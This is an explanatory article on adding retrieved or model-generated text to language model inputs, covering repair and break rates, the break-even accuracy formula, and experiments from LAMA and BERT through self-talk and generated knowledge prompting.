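# Adding context to language models: retrieval, generated clarifications, and when extra text helps or hurts

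## What is context expansion, and how can it help or hurt?

Context expansion means automatically adding text to a language model's input, beyond the task itself, before the model answers. For example, when someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's election, the software around the model may search the web and add a few news articles to the input before running the model. The extra text can also come from a model, which first writes some background on the question and then answers with that background in its input. Developers use both techniques routinely, and either one can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

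### What an answer draws on

A language model is a program that predicts text. From the text so far, the program computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, appends it and computes again. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the process as

$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

Here $C$ is the context (everything in the input), $Y$ is the output, made up of pieces $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. These are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Context expansion changes $C$ but not $\theta$, so anyone who can send text to a model can do it without retraining the model.

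Engineers call the pieces tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the input and the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model page, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model page from September 2026, a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words with the company's current tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), compared with about 750,000 with the older one, which matches OpenAI's estimate.

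Either figure is the length of a very long novel, so a single question with a few passages attached will almost never exceed the window. But extra text that fits may not help. In *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows.

A language model can draw on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights alone, and on any text in its input. Answering without added text is called closed-book answering, by analogy with an exam. Parametric knowledge has an end date, which developers publish as a knowledge cutoff. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. Facts about anything that happened later have to come from the context.

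A model still receives some input in a closed-book test. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about how forests, lakes and towns have changed over four decades of satellite imagery. For the closed-book runs, they removed the imagery but kept the question and the site's coordinates. They defined the gain from the record as the score with imagery minus the closed-book score. Researchers measure the effect of added text with the same subtraction.

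### Adding text and rewording the question

*Thinking Aloud* (Betz, Richardson and Voigt, 2021) defines dynamic context expansion as automatically retrieving or generating "additional context, over and above the task data" and adding it to the query. In that study, the early model GPT-2 wrote notes on logic puzzles before answering them. "Dynamic" means that the system finds or writes the text for the particular problem, so a fixed instruction that accompanies every question is at most a borderline case.

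Context expansion differs from dynamic templating, which automatically rewords each query. Models are sensitive to phrasing, and earlier researchers exploited this by mining better phrasings from sources such as Wikipedia, paraphrasing prompts by translating them into another language and back, and pooling several prompts. For example, templating might turn "Who wrote the song Going to Kansas City?" into the unfinished sentence "The writers of the song Going to Kansas City are", which a text predictor may complete more reliably. The new wording adds no facts, whereas context expansion leaves the question unchanged and puts other text next to it.

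The common instruction to reason step by step involves both rewording and expansion. It contains no facts, like other rewording, but it leads the model to expand the context by writing a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer. By the equation above, every token of the trace then affects the tokens that follow.

A broader term, context engineering, has come into use since 2025. Mei and colleagues apply it to assembling the whole input, which includes instructions, tool descriptions, memory of earlier conversations, the state of the surrounding system, outside knowledge and the user's request. Context expansion is the part of context engineering that adds extra information for the question.

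### Where the text comes from, and when it arrives

The Kansas City question is a real test item. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), a model answered it closed-book and wrongly named Charlie Christian, a jazz guitarist. Three kinds of added text might correct the answer.

A retriever, which searches a collection and returns passages for a query, found a Wikipedia article describing "Kansas City" as "a rhythm and blues song written by Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller". With the article in its input, the model changed its answer to the correct one, Leiber and Stoller. Answering with retrieved passages in the input is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the model that receives the question and the passages is called the reader.

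A generated document is a passage that a model writes as background and that the reader model then receives like a retrieved one. For example, a model might write, "Kansas City is a rhythm and blues standard written in 1952 by the songwriting team Leiber and Stoller." Whether it produces that sentence depends on its weights. A model that names Charlie Christian as the songwriter when it answers without documents could just as easily write a fluent paragraph about how Christian composed the song, and that paragraph would then appear in the input as if it were evidence.

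A clarification is a short statement that supplies a missing fact or settles what the question means. For a question about who wrote "Going to Kansas City," it might be "The song people call 'Going to Kansas City' is titled 'Kansas City.'" This doesn't contain the answer, so it helps only if the model's weights link the songwriters to the proper title more strongly than to the nickname.

Retrieval can add facts that no model's weights contain, as long as the collection has them and the search finds them. Generated documents and clarifications can come from a second model or from the answering model itself. A second model can add whatever its own weights contain, which helps most when it is larger or more specialised than the answering model. When one model does both jobs, which Betz and colleagues call bootstrapping, no outside facts enter. Any gain has to come from better use of what the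 weights already contain, for instance by writing out an intermediate step or recalling a related fact before answering. Reasoning models do this routinely, and Anthropic counts their thinking toward the context window like any other text.

Whatever the source of the added text, many systems add it once, before the model answers, while others add it repeatedly as the answer takes shape. Among the methods that Betz and colleagues compared, one had the model write a continuation in a single pass and kept the first four sentences. Another had the model write one sentence, added it to the context, and prompted the model again, until there were four. Agents, which are models running in a loop with tools such as web search, do the same with retrieved text. They search, read, and search again with the earlier results still in the context. With repetition, a later step can correct an earlier one,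 but an early mistake can also affect everything after it.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues studied a setup between these two. Their model first answered closed-book, then received its draft, five retrieved passages, and an instruction to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer.

### Repairs, breaks and the break-even point

In the same experiment, the model also replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after retrieval. When asked who Henry VIII's second wife was, it gave the correct closed-book answer, Anne Boleyn. The top retrieved passage, an article about a film, confirmed that answer but also mentioned the king's later marriage to Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

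Adding text to a whole set of questions therefore has two effects, and they need separate measures. The repair rate $r$ is the share of questions answered wrongly without the added text that become right with it. The break rate $b$ is the share of questions answered rightly without the added text that become wrong with it. Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, use the same pair under the names fix rate and break rate. If $A$ is closed-book accuracy, repairs can happen only among the $1 - A$ of questions that were wrong and breaks only among the $A$ that were right, so

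$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - A)\,r - A\,b$$

Suppose added text corrects a quarter of a model's wrong answers ($r = 0.25$) and turns a tenth of its right answers wrong ($b = 0.10$). On 100 questions, a model that gets 30 right closed-book would gain 17.5 correct answers on average from the 70 it got wrong and lose 3 of the 30 it got right, so its accuracy would rise by 14.5 points. A model that gets 90 right closed-book would gain 2.5 and lose 9, so its accuracy would fall by 6.5 points, even though the two rates are the same.

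The break-even point follows by setting the change to zero. The right-hand side equals $r - A(r + b)$, a straight line that falls from $+r$, for a model that gets nothing right, to $-b$ for one that gets everything right. Added text therefore helps only while

$$A < \frac{r}{r + b}$$

With the rates above, the break-even point is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. It depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving both would halve every gain and loss but leave the break-even point unchanged.

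Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, reach the same rule in terms of the miss rate, $m = 1 - A$, for models that check and revise their own answers to financial questions. They find revision worthwhile when $m$ is at least $d/(f + d)$, where $f$ is the share of missed content that revision recovers and $d$ is the share of correct content that it damages. They present this as a rule for the average over new questions, not a guarantee for any single one.

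The formula is an accounting identity, so it is exactly true for one model, one set of questions and one kind of added text. It predicts the result for a different model only if $r$ and $b$ stay the same, and there is reason to doubt that they will. The questions a strong model still gets wrong are presumably harder than the ones a weak model gets wrong, so the same passage may repair fewer of them.

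Accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a system corrects and how many right answers it breaks. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give the example of two systems that each raise accuracy by 3 points. One corrects the answers to 3% of all questions and breaks none, while the other corrects 13% and breaks 10%. Predicting which answers will break would help a lot with the second system but not with the first.

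### Measured rates

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues measured both effects on 25,870 trivia-style questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Closed-book accuracy was 47.4%. They report repairs and breaks as shares of all questions, so $r$ is the repaired share divided by the share that was wrong, and $b$ is the broken share divided by the share that was right. With Dense Passage Retrieval, an established search method, revision repaired 9.32% of all questions ($r$ of about 0.18) and broke 3.05% ($b$ of about 0.06). With a better pipeline, in which a second model re-sorted the search results, $r$ rose to about 0.26 and $b$ hardly changed. Closed-book accuracy was well below the break-even point in both cases, and revision raised accuracy by 6.3 and 10.4 points.

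Prakash and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on 340 questions about spatial relations in images, where it already got 87.4% right. A generic prompt to reason, the same for every question, lowered accuracy to 76.2% and made 15.5% of the right answers wrong. These percentages imply that it broke about 46 right answers and repaired about 8 wrong ones. Prompts matched to the likely type of error kept accuracy at 87.6%. They repaired about 9 answers but broke only about 8, which accounts for nearly all the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt.

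In the financial study, a generic instruction to check the draft against the evidence recovered 8.1% of the required facts that answers had missed and damaged 6.7% of those they had right. These are percentages of facts within answers, so they are only roughly comparable with the other figures.

| What the model received | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages plus its own draft (Kashani Motlagh and colleagues) | 17.7% | 6.4% | 73% |
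| The same, with re-sorted search results | 25.5% | 6.5% | 80% |
| Generic reasoning prompt, image questions (Prakash and colleagues) | 18.6% | 15.5% | 55% |
| Generic instruction to check the draft (Guo and colleagues) | 8.1% | 6.7% | 55% |

The rates also depend on how the reader uses a passage. When Llama 3.1 8B answered from scratch using the passages found by Dense Passage Retrieval, without its draft, its accuracy rose 1.7 points to 49.1%, compared with a gain of 6.3 points when it revised the draft. OLMo 3 7B, another small model, did better answering from scratch than revising.

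Whether retrieval helps also depends on the kind of question. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found, in a manual review of cases, that retrieval mostly helped when it supplied one concrete item, such as a year or a name. For example, the paper's small model dated the election of the first Australian prime minister to 1977 without retrieval and to 1901 with it. Retrieval made little difference on a set of math word problems.

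Poor passages can raise the break rate far above any in the table. In *M4-RAG* (2025), a study of questions about images in many languages, only 40–60% of initially correct answers survived when the retrieved material scored low for relevance, a break rate of 0.4 to 0.6. With a break rate of 0.5 and a repair rate of 0.25, the break-even point is 0.33, so a model with closed-book accuracy above that would do better with no added text. Larger models in that study kept more of their correct answers, but they were also less likely to give up a wrong answer when the retrieved evidence was good. Both rates therefore fell with size, and whether added text helps larger models more or less depends on which rate falls faster.

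## Why did retrieved text help and generated text hurt in 2020?

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, asked one model the same factual questions several times, changing only the added text. Adding a retrieved paragraph raised its average accuracy from 30.5% to 42.8%, while adding a passage written by another model lowered it to 29.0%. They also counted how many answers each kind of text improved or worsened, which lets us calculate repair and break rates.

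### The questions and the readers

The questions came from LAMA, a test of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built it for *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) by turning facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____". The model ranks about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap, and an answer counts as right only if the correct word comes first, a measure called precision at one. Every answer is a single token. Always guessing a relation's most common answer, such as the same city for every birthplace, scored 22.0% on T-REx, the largest part of the test, so a right answer doesn't always mean that the model has stored the fact.

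The 2020 experiment used 34,039 facts from T-REx, covering 41 kinds of relation; 5,527 facts from Google-RE about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death; and 305 questions adapted from the reading test SQuAD. The overall average gives each relation equal weight and counts SQuAD as one relation, so T-REx supplies 41 of the 45 scores averaged.

The main reader was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it by hiding 15% of the tokens in a text and having it predict them from the words on both sides. Models trained this way, called masked language models, learn to fill gaps, so they can take the LAMA test without extra training. The other reader was RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 reworking of BERT. Neither model had been trained to answer questions from a passage.

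### How the researchers made each text

BERT accepts two stretches of text at once, with a separator token between them and a label on every token for the stretch it belongs to. The question went into one stretch and the added text into the other. There were four kinds of added text:

- **Oracle:** the Wikipedia snippet that comes with each LAMA fact, cut to at most five sentences. It often contains the answer.
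- **Retrieved:** the top paragraph from the search component of DrQA, a 2017 question-answering system that matches the words of a question against Wikipedia.
- **Generated:** five sentences from a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on news articles. Its prompt was the question in ordinary form, such as "Where was Dante born?", and it wrote whatever seemed likely to come next.
- **Mismatched:** the oracle text of another question about the same relation with a different answer. A question about one person's birthplace might come with a passage about someone born elsewhere.

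The generator was not a reliable source. *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which people checked sentences that such a model wrote about the most visited Wikipedia pages. The 2020 experiment later used one of the tested methods, delayed beam search, which picks the start of each sentence partly at random and then looks for a highly probable ending. With that method, the checkers found support for 35.4% of the sentences, and about half of the sentences they could either support or refute were false. With ordinary beam search, 44.6% were supported, but the model repeated itself more. A smaller share of sentences was supported for randomly chosen Wikipedia pages than for popular ones, and many LAMA questions are about obscure people.

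### Results

The table gives BERT-large's precision at one, in percent. In a one-to-one relation, such as a country and its capital, each subject has one answer and each answer belongs to one subject.

| Questions | No text | Mismatched | Generated | Retrieved | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 74.5 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 91.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 34.2 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 67.3 |
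| T-REx, many-to-many | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 32.0 | 52.4 |
| T-REx, all | 32.3 | 31.8 | 31.1 | 43.1 | 62.6 |
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 40.8 | 78.0 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 17.4 | 15.8 | 34.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 30.5 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 42.8 | 63.6 |

Retrieved text helped on 34 of the 41 T-REx relations. BERT with retrieved text also did far better on average than DrQA (27.2%), whose reader was trained on question answering. DrQA was slightly ahead on Google-RE and SQuAD.

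The harm from generated text is less clear-cut. Such text helped on 13 T-REx relations, and the average loss was only 1.5 points. Petroni and colleagues report that retrieved and oracle text differed significantly from every other condition, but they don't list a significant difference between generated text and no text. The loss was larger on Google-RE, where accuracy fell by half.

### Repairs and breaks

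On T-REx, retrieved text improved 17.2% of all answers and worsened 6.3%, while generated text improved 7.0% and worsened 8.2%. Since BERT got 32.3% right without added text, these shares give the following rates.

| Added text | Improved | Worsened | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 30% |
| Generated | 7.0% | 8.2% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 29% |
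| Retrieved | 17.2% | 6.3% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Oracle | 34.0% | 3.6% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 82% |

BERT's 32.3% is well below the break-even point for retrieved text and slightly above the one for generated text, so the rates imply a gain of 10.9 points with retrieved text and a loss of 1.2 with generated text. The break rates are fairly close, and most of the difference comes from the repair rate, which was two and a half times as high for retrieved text.

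The T-REx rates don't carry over to Google-RE. BERT got only 10.5% right there, so those rates would give a gain of about 6.5 points, but generated text lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. To do that, the text must have made at least about half of BERT's right answers wrong. One plausible reason is that the generator knew little about the people in Google-RE, so its passages rarely corrected a wrong answer.

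### Whether the text contained the answer

The researchers also split the T-REx changes by whether the correct answer appeared in the added text. Each figure is a share of all T-REx answers.

| Added text | Improved, answer in text | Worsened, answer in text | Improved, answer not in text | Worsened, answer not in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Retrieved | 14.0% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

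Generated text that contained the answer did help, improving more than two answers for each one it made worse. About 9 of the roughly 12 points separating retrieved and generated text come from texts that contained the answer, and the other 3 come from texts that didn't. Retrieved paragraphs without the answer lowered the score by a net 0.7 points, while generated passages without it lowered the score by 3.7 points.

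Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, repeated the retrieval test on T-REx with BERT-large and the same search method. The answer was in 45.3% of the retrieved paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% on questions whose retrieved paragraph contained the answer, and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% on the rest.

A passage can also help without stating the answer. In the 2020 experiment, for example, when asked what field Allan Sandage works in, BERT answered "engineering" without added text. With a retrieved paragraph about variable stars in another galaxy, it correctly answered "astronomy". When Cao and colleagues hid the answer wherever it occurred in the paragraphs, overall accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 30.4% for no text and 41.4% for the full paragraphs, so about half the gain remained. Most of the remaining gain came from passages in which BERT could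 work out the hidden word from the rest.

Sometimes the text only shows what kind of answer to give. Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples of the same relation in front of each question, none containing the correct answer, and BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from BERT choosing words of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, and the examples hardly helped it choose the right city.

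### Why mismatched text did so little harm

Mismatched text lowered average accuracy by only half a point, even though it often named a wrong answer of the right type. Petroni and colleagues attribute this to how BERT was trained. It learned both to restore hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Half of its training pairs were consecutive passages and half were random, and the trained model told them apart with 97–98% accuracy. They hypothesize that BERT learned to make little use of the second passage when it looks unrelated to the first, because an unrelated passage didn't help it restore the hidden words.

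The classifier's results on T-REx fit this account. It classified 14.0% of the mismatched texts as a continuation of the question, compared with 89.7% of the retrieved texts, 94.5% of the oracle texts and 97.0% of the generated texts. The high rate for generated text is expected, because the generator wrote its text as a continuation of the question. The classifier tests for continuity, not truth, so a fluent passage with a wrong fact in it can pass.

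For Sandage, the generator wrote "How many hours a week does he work?" and then discussed his pay. The classifier gave this text a probability of 1.0, and BERT's answer changed from "engineering" to "finance". For Giacomo Tedesco, an Italian football midfielder, the generator described someone who plays fullback, wing or centre, apparently a rugby player. The classifier also gave that passage a probability of 1.0, and BERT answered "fullback".

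Wrong words do the most damage when they are plausible. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, put a single wrong word in front of LAMA questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ____", for example, BERT answered "talk". On the 7,034 many-to-one T-REx facts, a random word made 22.1% of the correct answers wrong, while a wrong word that BERT had already ranked highly made 59.9% wrong. A fluent generator that doesn't know a fact tends to produce plausible wrong words like these. Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, likewise found that distracting text confused models more when it was close in meaning to the evidence.

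The 2020 experiment also joined the question and the text into a single segment to test how much keeping them separate mattered. Mismatched text then lowered BERT's accuracy by 12.4 points instead of 0.5, a net loss of about 40% of its correct answers. RoBERTa, which has no next-sentence training, was more vulnerable to mismatched text, and separating the question from the text made much less difference to it.

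This evidence supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. RoBERTa is an imperfect comparison because Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) also trained it for longer and on more data, including 63 million news articles. Separation also improved BERT's results with oracle text, almost all of which the classifier accepted, so the separator probably does something besides screening out irrelevant passages. The screening was also incomplete. The mismatched passage for Sandage, about Darwinism, scored 0.0, but BERT still changed its answer to "psychology". A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in next-sentence training.

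Liu and colleagues did make that comparison with a smaller BERT and found that dropping next-sentence training left scores on standard benchmarks equal or slightly better. But their models first trained on labelled examples of each benchmark, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model without that training handles irrelevant text. Petroni and colleagues argued that the field had judged next-sentence training on too narrow a set of uses. Developers have mostly stopped using it. For example, *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that it adds little to later performance.

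### How far the result carries

The readers were small masked models that could take in 512 tokens and had to predict a single word. They couldn't decline to answer, so some of the correct answers they lost when text was added had been lucky guesses. To measure how much guessing helps on LAMA, Cao and colleagues built a similar test in which every answer to a relation is equally common. BERT-large scored 16.5% on it, compared with 30.4% on T-REx.

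Current systems can respond to irrelevant text quite differently from BERT, which largely ignored it, kept its own answers, and lost half a point of accuracy. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a system instructed to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, it followed that instruction and declined all 147 questions, including those it could answer closed-book. With ordinary retrieved text, it was about six points less accurate than with none, though the closed-book runs necessarily used a different instruction.

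The result for generated text depends most on the generator. It had 1.4 billion parameters, about four times as many as BERT-large, but it had trained on news, while BERT had trained on Wikipedia, where the LAMA facts come from. It was given only the question, with no instruction to write background, so it continued from there. After a question about Sandage's field, it wrote more questions about his hours and pay. Betz and colleagues contrasted this unguided text with self-talk, a method from the same year in which a model writes clarifications in a set format. Self-talk improved answers to commonsense questions. Later experiments with larger generators also got better results from whole generated documents.

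## What do generated clarifications add?

A clarification can supply a fact that the answer depends on, or it can settle what the question means. The question "Do golfers try to get a higher score than everyone else?" is clear, but a model that answers "yes" is missing the fact that the lowest score wins. "Who played Annie?" is unclear because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, and more facts about the actresses won't show which version the user means.

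A model can often write the missing fact itself, since its weights may contain facts that its first answer doesn't reflect. *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Sahu, Cogswell et al., 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, which judged a mix of cranberry and grape juice to be a deadly poison but answered correctly when asked whether the two juices together are poisonous. The user's intention, however, isn't in the weights, so a model can only guess it, cover several possibilities, or ask.

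### Self-talk

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, had language models write clarifications for six multiple-choice tests of common sense. Without clarifications, their baseline inserts each answer option into the text of the question, computes how improbable the result is under a language model, and picks the option with the least improbable text. The measure is the average loss per token,

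$$\mathrm{CE}(t_1 \dots t_n) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

so a lower loss means more probable text. Self-talk adds clarifications before this scoring. One test item asks which of two graduates, Brett and Ian, took longer to find a job, when only Brett had an internship. The steps are:

1. **Write questions.** The researchers wrote a set of openings for each test, such as "What is the purpose of". The model sees the item followed by an opening and completes the question, adding at most six tokens. It does this five times per opening, and one result might be "What is the purpose of the internship?"
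2. **Write answers.** Each opening has a matching start for the answer, here "The purpose of the internship is". The model completes it ten times with at most ten tokens, and one result might be "to help people find jobs".
3. **Keep the answers.** The program discards the questions and any malformed answers. The remaining statements are the clarifications.
4. **Score the options.** The program combines every option with every clarification and keeps the lowest loss for each option.

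In symbols, if $\text{opt}_i$ is the text with option $a_i$ filled in and $CL$ is the list of clarifications,

$$\text{score}(a_i) = \min_{cl \in CL} \mathrm{CE}(\text{opt}_i + cl)$$

and the option with the lowest score wins. The sampling is deliberately cautious. When writing questions, the model draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 20% of the probability, and when writing answers it draws from those that hold 50%. Shwartz and colleagues chose these low values because the resulting text was more often true, though also blander.

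The scoring rule pairs each option with the clarification that lowers its loss the most, or with none if that works better. Clarifications therefore never raise an option's loss, but they can change the answer by lowering a wrong option's loss more than the right one's. Suppose the right option starts at 3.0 and a wrong one at 3.1. If the best clarification for the right option lowers its loss to 2.9, and a different clarification lowers the wrong option's loss to 2.7, the model switches to the wrong answer. The rule does not check whether a clarification is true or relevant, and each opening can produce up to 50 of them, so there are many chances for one to fit a wrong option by accident.

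A true statement can also lead a model to the wrong answer. One question asked what people usually feel when falling in love, with "happiness" and "suffering" among the options. A variant of the method that used common phrases from the web produced the clarification "Suffering from unrequited love", which led to the wrong answer.

### Gains and losses with self-talk

The table gives accuracy in percent for the best setup of each kind, which the researchers chose using separate development questions. The last column uses clarifications from COMeT, a model trained on a collection of everyday causes and effects. The COPA figures are accuracies on the development questions themselves.

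| Test | Subject | No clarification | Self-talk | COMeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causes and effects | 53.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 63.4 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| MC-TACO | Order and duration of events | 50.6 | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 41.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 |
| WinoGrande | What a gap in a sentence refers to | 54.8 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General concepts | 34.0 | 26.9 | 36.2 |

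Self-talk improved scores on four of the six tests, left WinoGrande almost unchanged, and lowered the CommonsenseQA score by 7.1 points. The gains are probably somewhat larger than usual because they come from the best setup. On PIQA's development questions, the average gain across all the scoring models was about 4 points, whichever of eight language models wrote the clarifications.

Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell just as consistently, by 3 to 4 points for each of those eight. Even clarifications from ConceptNet, the database of related concepts on which the test is based, lowered it by 3.2 points. A likely reason is that many of the wrong options the test's creators chose are also related to the concept in the question. A true statement linking the two is therefore easy to find, and the scoring rule credits a wrong option for it just as it would the right one.

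Shwartz and colleagues then showed crowd workers clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among those that were at least understandable, the workers judged about 60% factually correct and only 40% helpful. One clarification that repaired an answer defined a zoo as an area where people can see animals in captivity, which doesn't address the question of whether the zoo or the aquarium was inside. The researchers suggest that such text may work by adding related words that shift the model's probabilities. A repaired answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the clarification as a reason.

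Some clarifications turned right answers wrong. Most of those examined were irrelevant, garbled, or relevant but not enough to pick the right option. In 12.4% of cases, the clarification supported another reasonable answer that the test counted as wrong.

Sahu and colleagues tested whether the kind of clarification matters. They sorted the question openings by the levels teachers use to grade comprehension, from recalling a fact to understanding it to applying it, and expected clarifications one level below the test question to help most. With GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 43.2% with clarifications of that level and 40.6% when the scoring rule could choose from all levels. On Social IQa, choosing from all levels did slightly better, 48.7% against 48.4%, and on WinoGrande the kind of clarification made no difference. These gaps are mostly within the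 variation between repeated runs, so the evidence that clarifications one level below help most is weak.

The size of the model generating the clarifications made a clearer difference. The small Distil-GPT2 generated usable clarifications at every level for 68 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, while the larger GPT-Neo did so for 1,118.

### Logic puzzles and GPT-2's shortcut

Common-sense questions make it hard to see why a clarification helped, so Betz and colleagues used artificial ChainRuler puzzles, in which they could control every fact and rule. A simple puzzle contains the fact "Jill is green", the rules "If someone is green, then they are loud" and "If someone is loud, then they are guilty", and a distracting rule, "If someone is empty, then they are innocent", all in random order. The model must choose between "Jill is guilty", "Jill is not guilty" and "Jill is innocent". Harder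 puzzles have longer chains and more distracting rules, and some require contraposition, which means inferring "if B, then A" from "if not A, then not B".

GPT-2 wrote notes on each puzzle, which Betz and colleagues call elaborations, and then chose the option with the highest probability given the puzzle and the notes. They compared six ways of producing the notes:

- **Free:** the model continues from the unanswered question and the word "Explain!".
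- **Three kinds with solved examples:** two solved puzzles come first. Their solutions show the conclusions along the way, the rules in the right order, or both in alternation.
- **Structured:** the model completes "Therefore, Jill" four separate times.
- **Recursive:** the model completes the same phrase four times, and each new sentence joins the puzzle before the model writes the next one.

Without notes, GPT-2's choices depended on how often an option's key word, such as "guilty", appeared in the "then" part of the rules, rather than on reasoning through the rules. When the researchers replaced all the "if" parts with unrelated statements, which destroys the logic of the puzzle, GPT-2's performance didn't change. Word counting works well when the distracting rules point to the right answer, but it does worse than guessing at random among the three options when several distracting rules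 point elsewhere.

In puzzles where the word count was misleading and accuracy was below chance, the best kind of generated notes raised accuracy by up to 9 points. With mild distraction, the gain was up to 6 points. Where the word count already favoured the right answer, notes lowered accuracy. Recursive notes did best on most puzzles without contraposition, while notes modelled on solved examples did best on the most difficult puzzles.

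With the notes, GPT-2 still took the shortcut of answering by word count, but the notes added an average of between 0.35 and 0.7 mentions of the correct answer's key word. Without notes, the probability of the correct answer was about 0.25 with no such mentions and above 0.8 with six. Betz and colleagues conclude that the reasoning happens while the model writes the notes, and that the final prediction "remains 'stupid'".

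If so, the quality of the notes should matter a great deal, and it did. The researchers measured how close in meaning the notes were to the original puzzle. On puzzles without contraposition, accuracy with the most faithful 7% of notes was higher than accuracy without notes, by 24 points for recursive notes and 16 points for structured notes. These are the best cases, selected after the fact, and the puzzles on which GPT-2 writes faithful notes may also be easier. Faithful notes were also uncommon, since about half of the recursive notes were one sentence repeated four times.

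### Generated knowledge prompting

Self-talk needs hand-written question openings for each test. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with examples. The method shows GPT-3 five questions, each paired with a useful statement, and has it write up to 20 statements for a new question. The example statements leave the model answering the question one easy step to take, rather than giving it the answer. For "Penguins have ____ wings", the statement is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird."

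The reader then answers the question once without a statement and once with each statement, and the most confident answer wins:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{0 \le m \le M} \; p(a \mid q_m)$$

Here $q_0$ is the question alone and $q_m$ is the question with statement $m$ in front. Unlike the similar rule in self-talk, this one uses probabilities that add up to one across the options, so a statement has to favour one option over the others and can't be selected just for being fluent. The rule can still choose a wrong option when a false statement makes that option look certain.

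The table shows accuracy in percent. T5 is a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and "trained" means that the reader model was first trained on question-answering data.

| Test and reader | No statement | Generated statements | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (missing numbers), T5 | 64.1 | 72.5 | 65.1 |
| QASC (school science), T5 | 48.2 | 58.3 | 76.9 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, trained | 70.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
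| CommonsenseQA, T5 | 39.9 | 47.3 | not tested |
| CommonsenseQA, trained | 85.2 | 85.3 | not tested |

How generated statements compare with retrieved text depends on the collection searched. Wikipedia and a set of general facts were little help with the missing numbers, while Google results did about as well as generated statements on CommonsenseQA 2.0. The QASC figure is a best case for retrieval, because the "retrieved" text was the pair of facts used to write each question.

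Self-talk also improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA in this experiment, from 39.9% to 45.4%, with GPT-3 writing the clarifications and T5 scoring the options. The method had lowered accuracy in 2020, when the writer was much smaller and a different model scored the options. On NumerSense, larger writers helped more. A version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters raised accuracy by 10.5 points, one with 6.7 billion raised it by 5.0, and versions with 1.3 billion or fewer gave no significant gain. The generator whose passages slightly lowered BERT's accuracy in 2020 had 1.4 billion parameters.

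Part of the gain on CommonsenseQA may come from GPT-3 passing its answers to T5, since putting only those answers before the question raised T5 to 51.8%. On NumerSense and QASC, generated statements beat answers alone by 5 to 6 points. GPT-3 also gained 9.0 points on NumerSense from statements it had written itself, so a second model isn't required. On CommonsenseQA, the trained reader gained almost nothing from generated statements, and random sentences did just as well.

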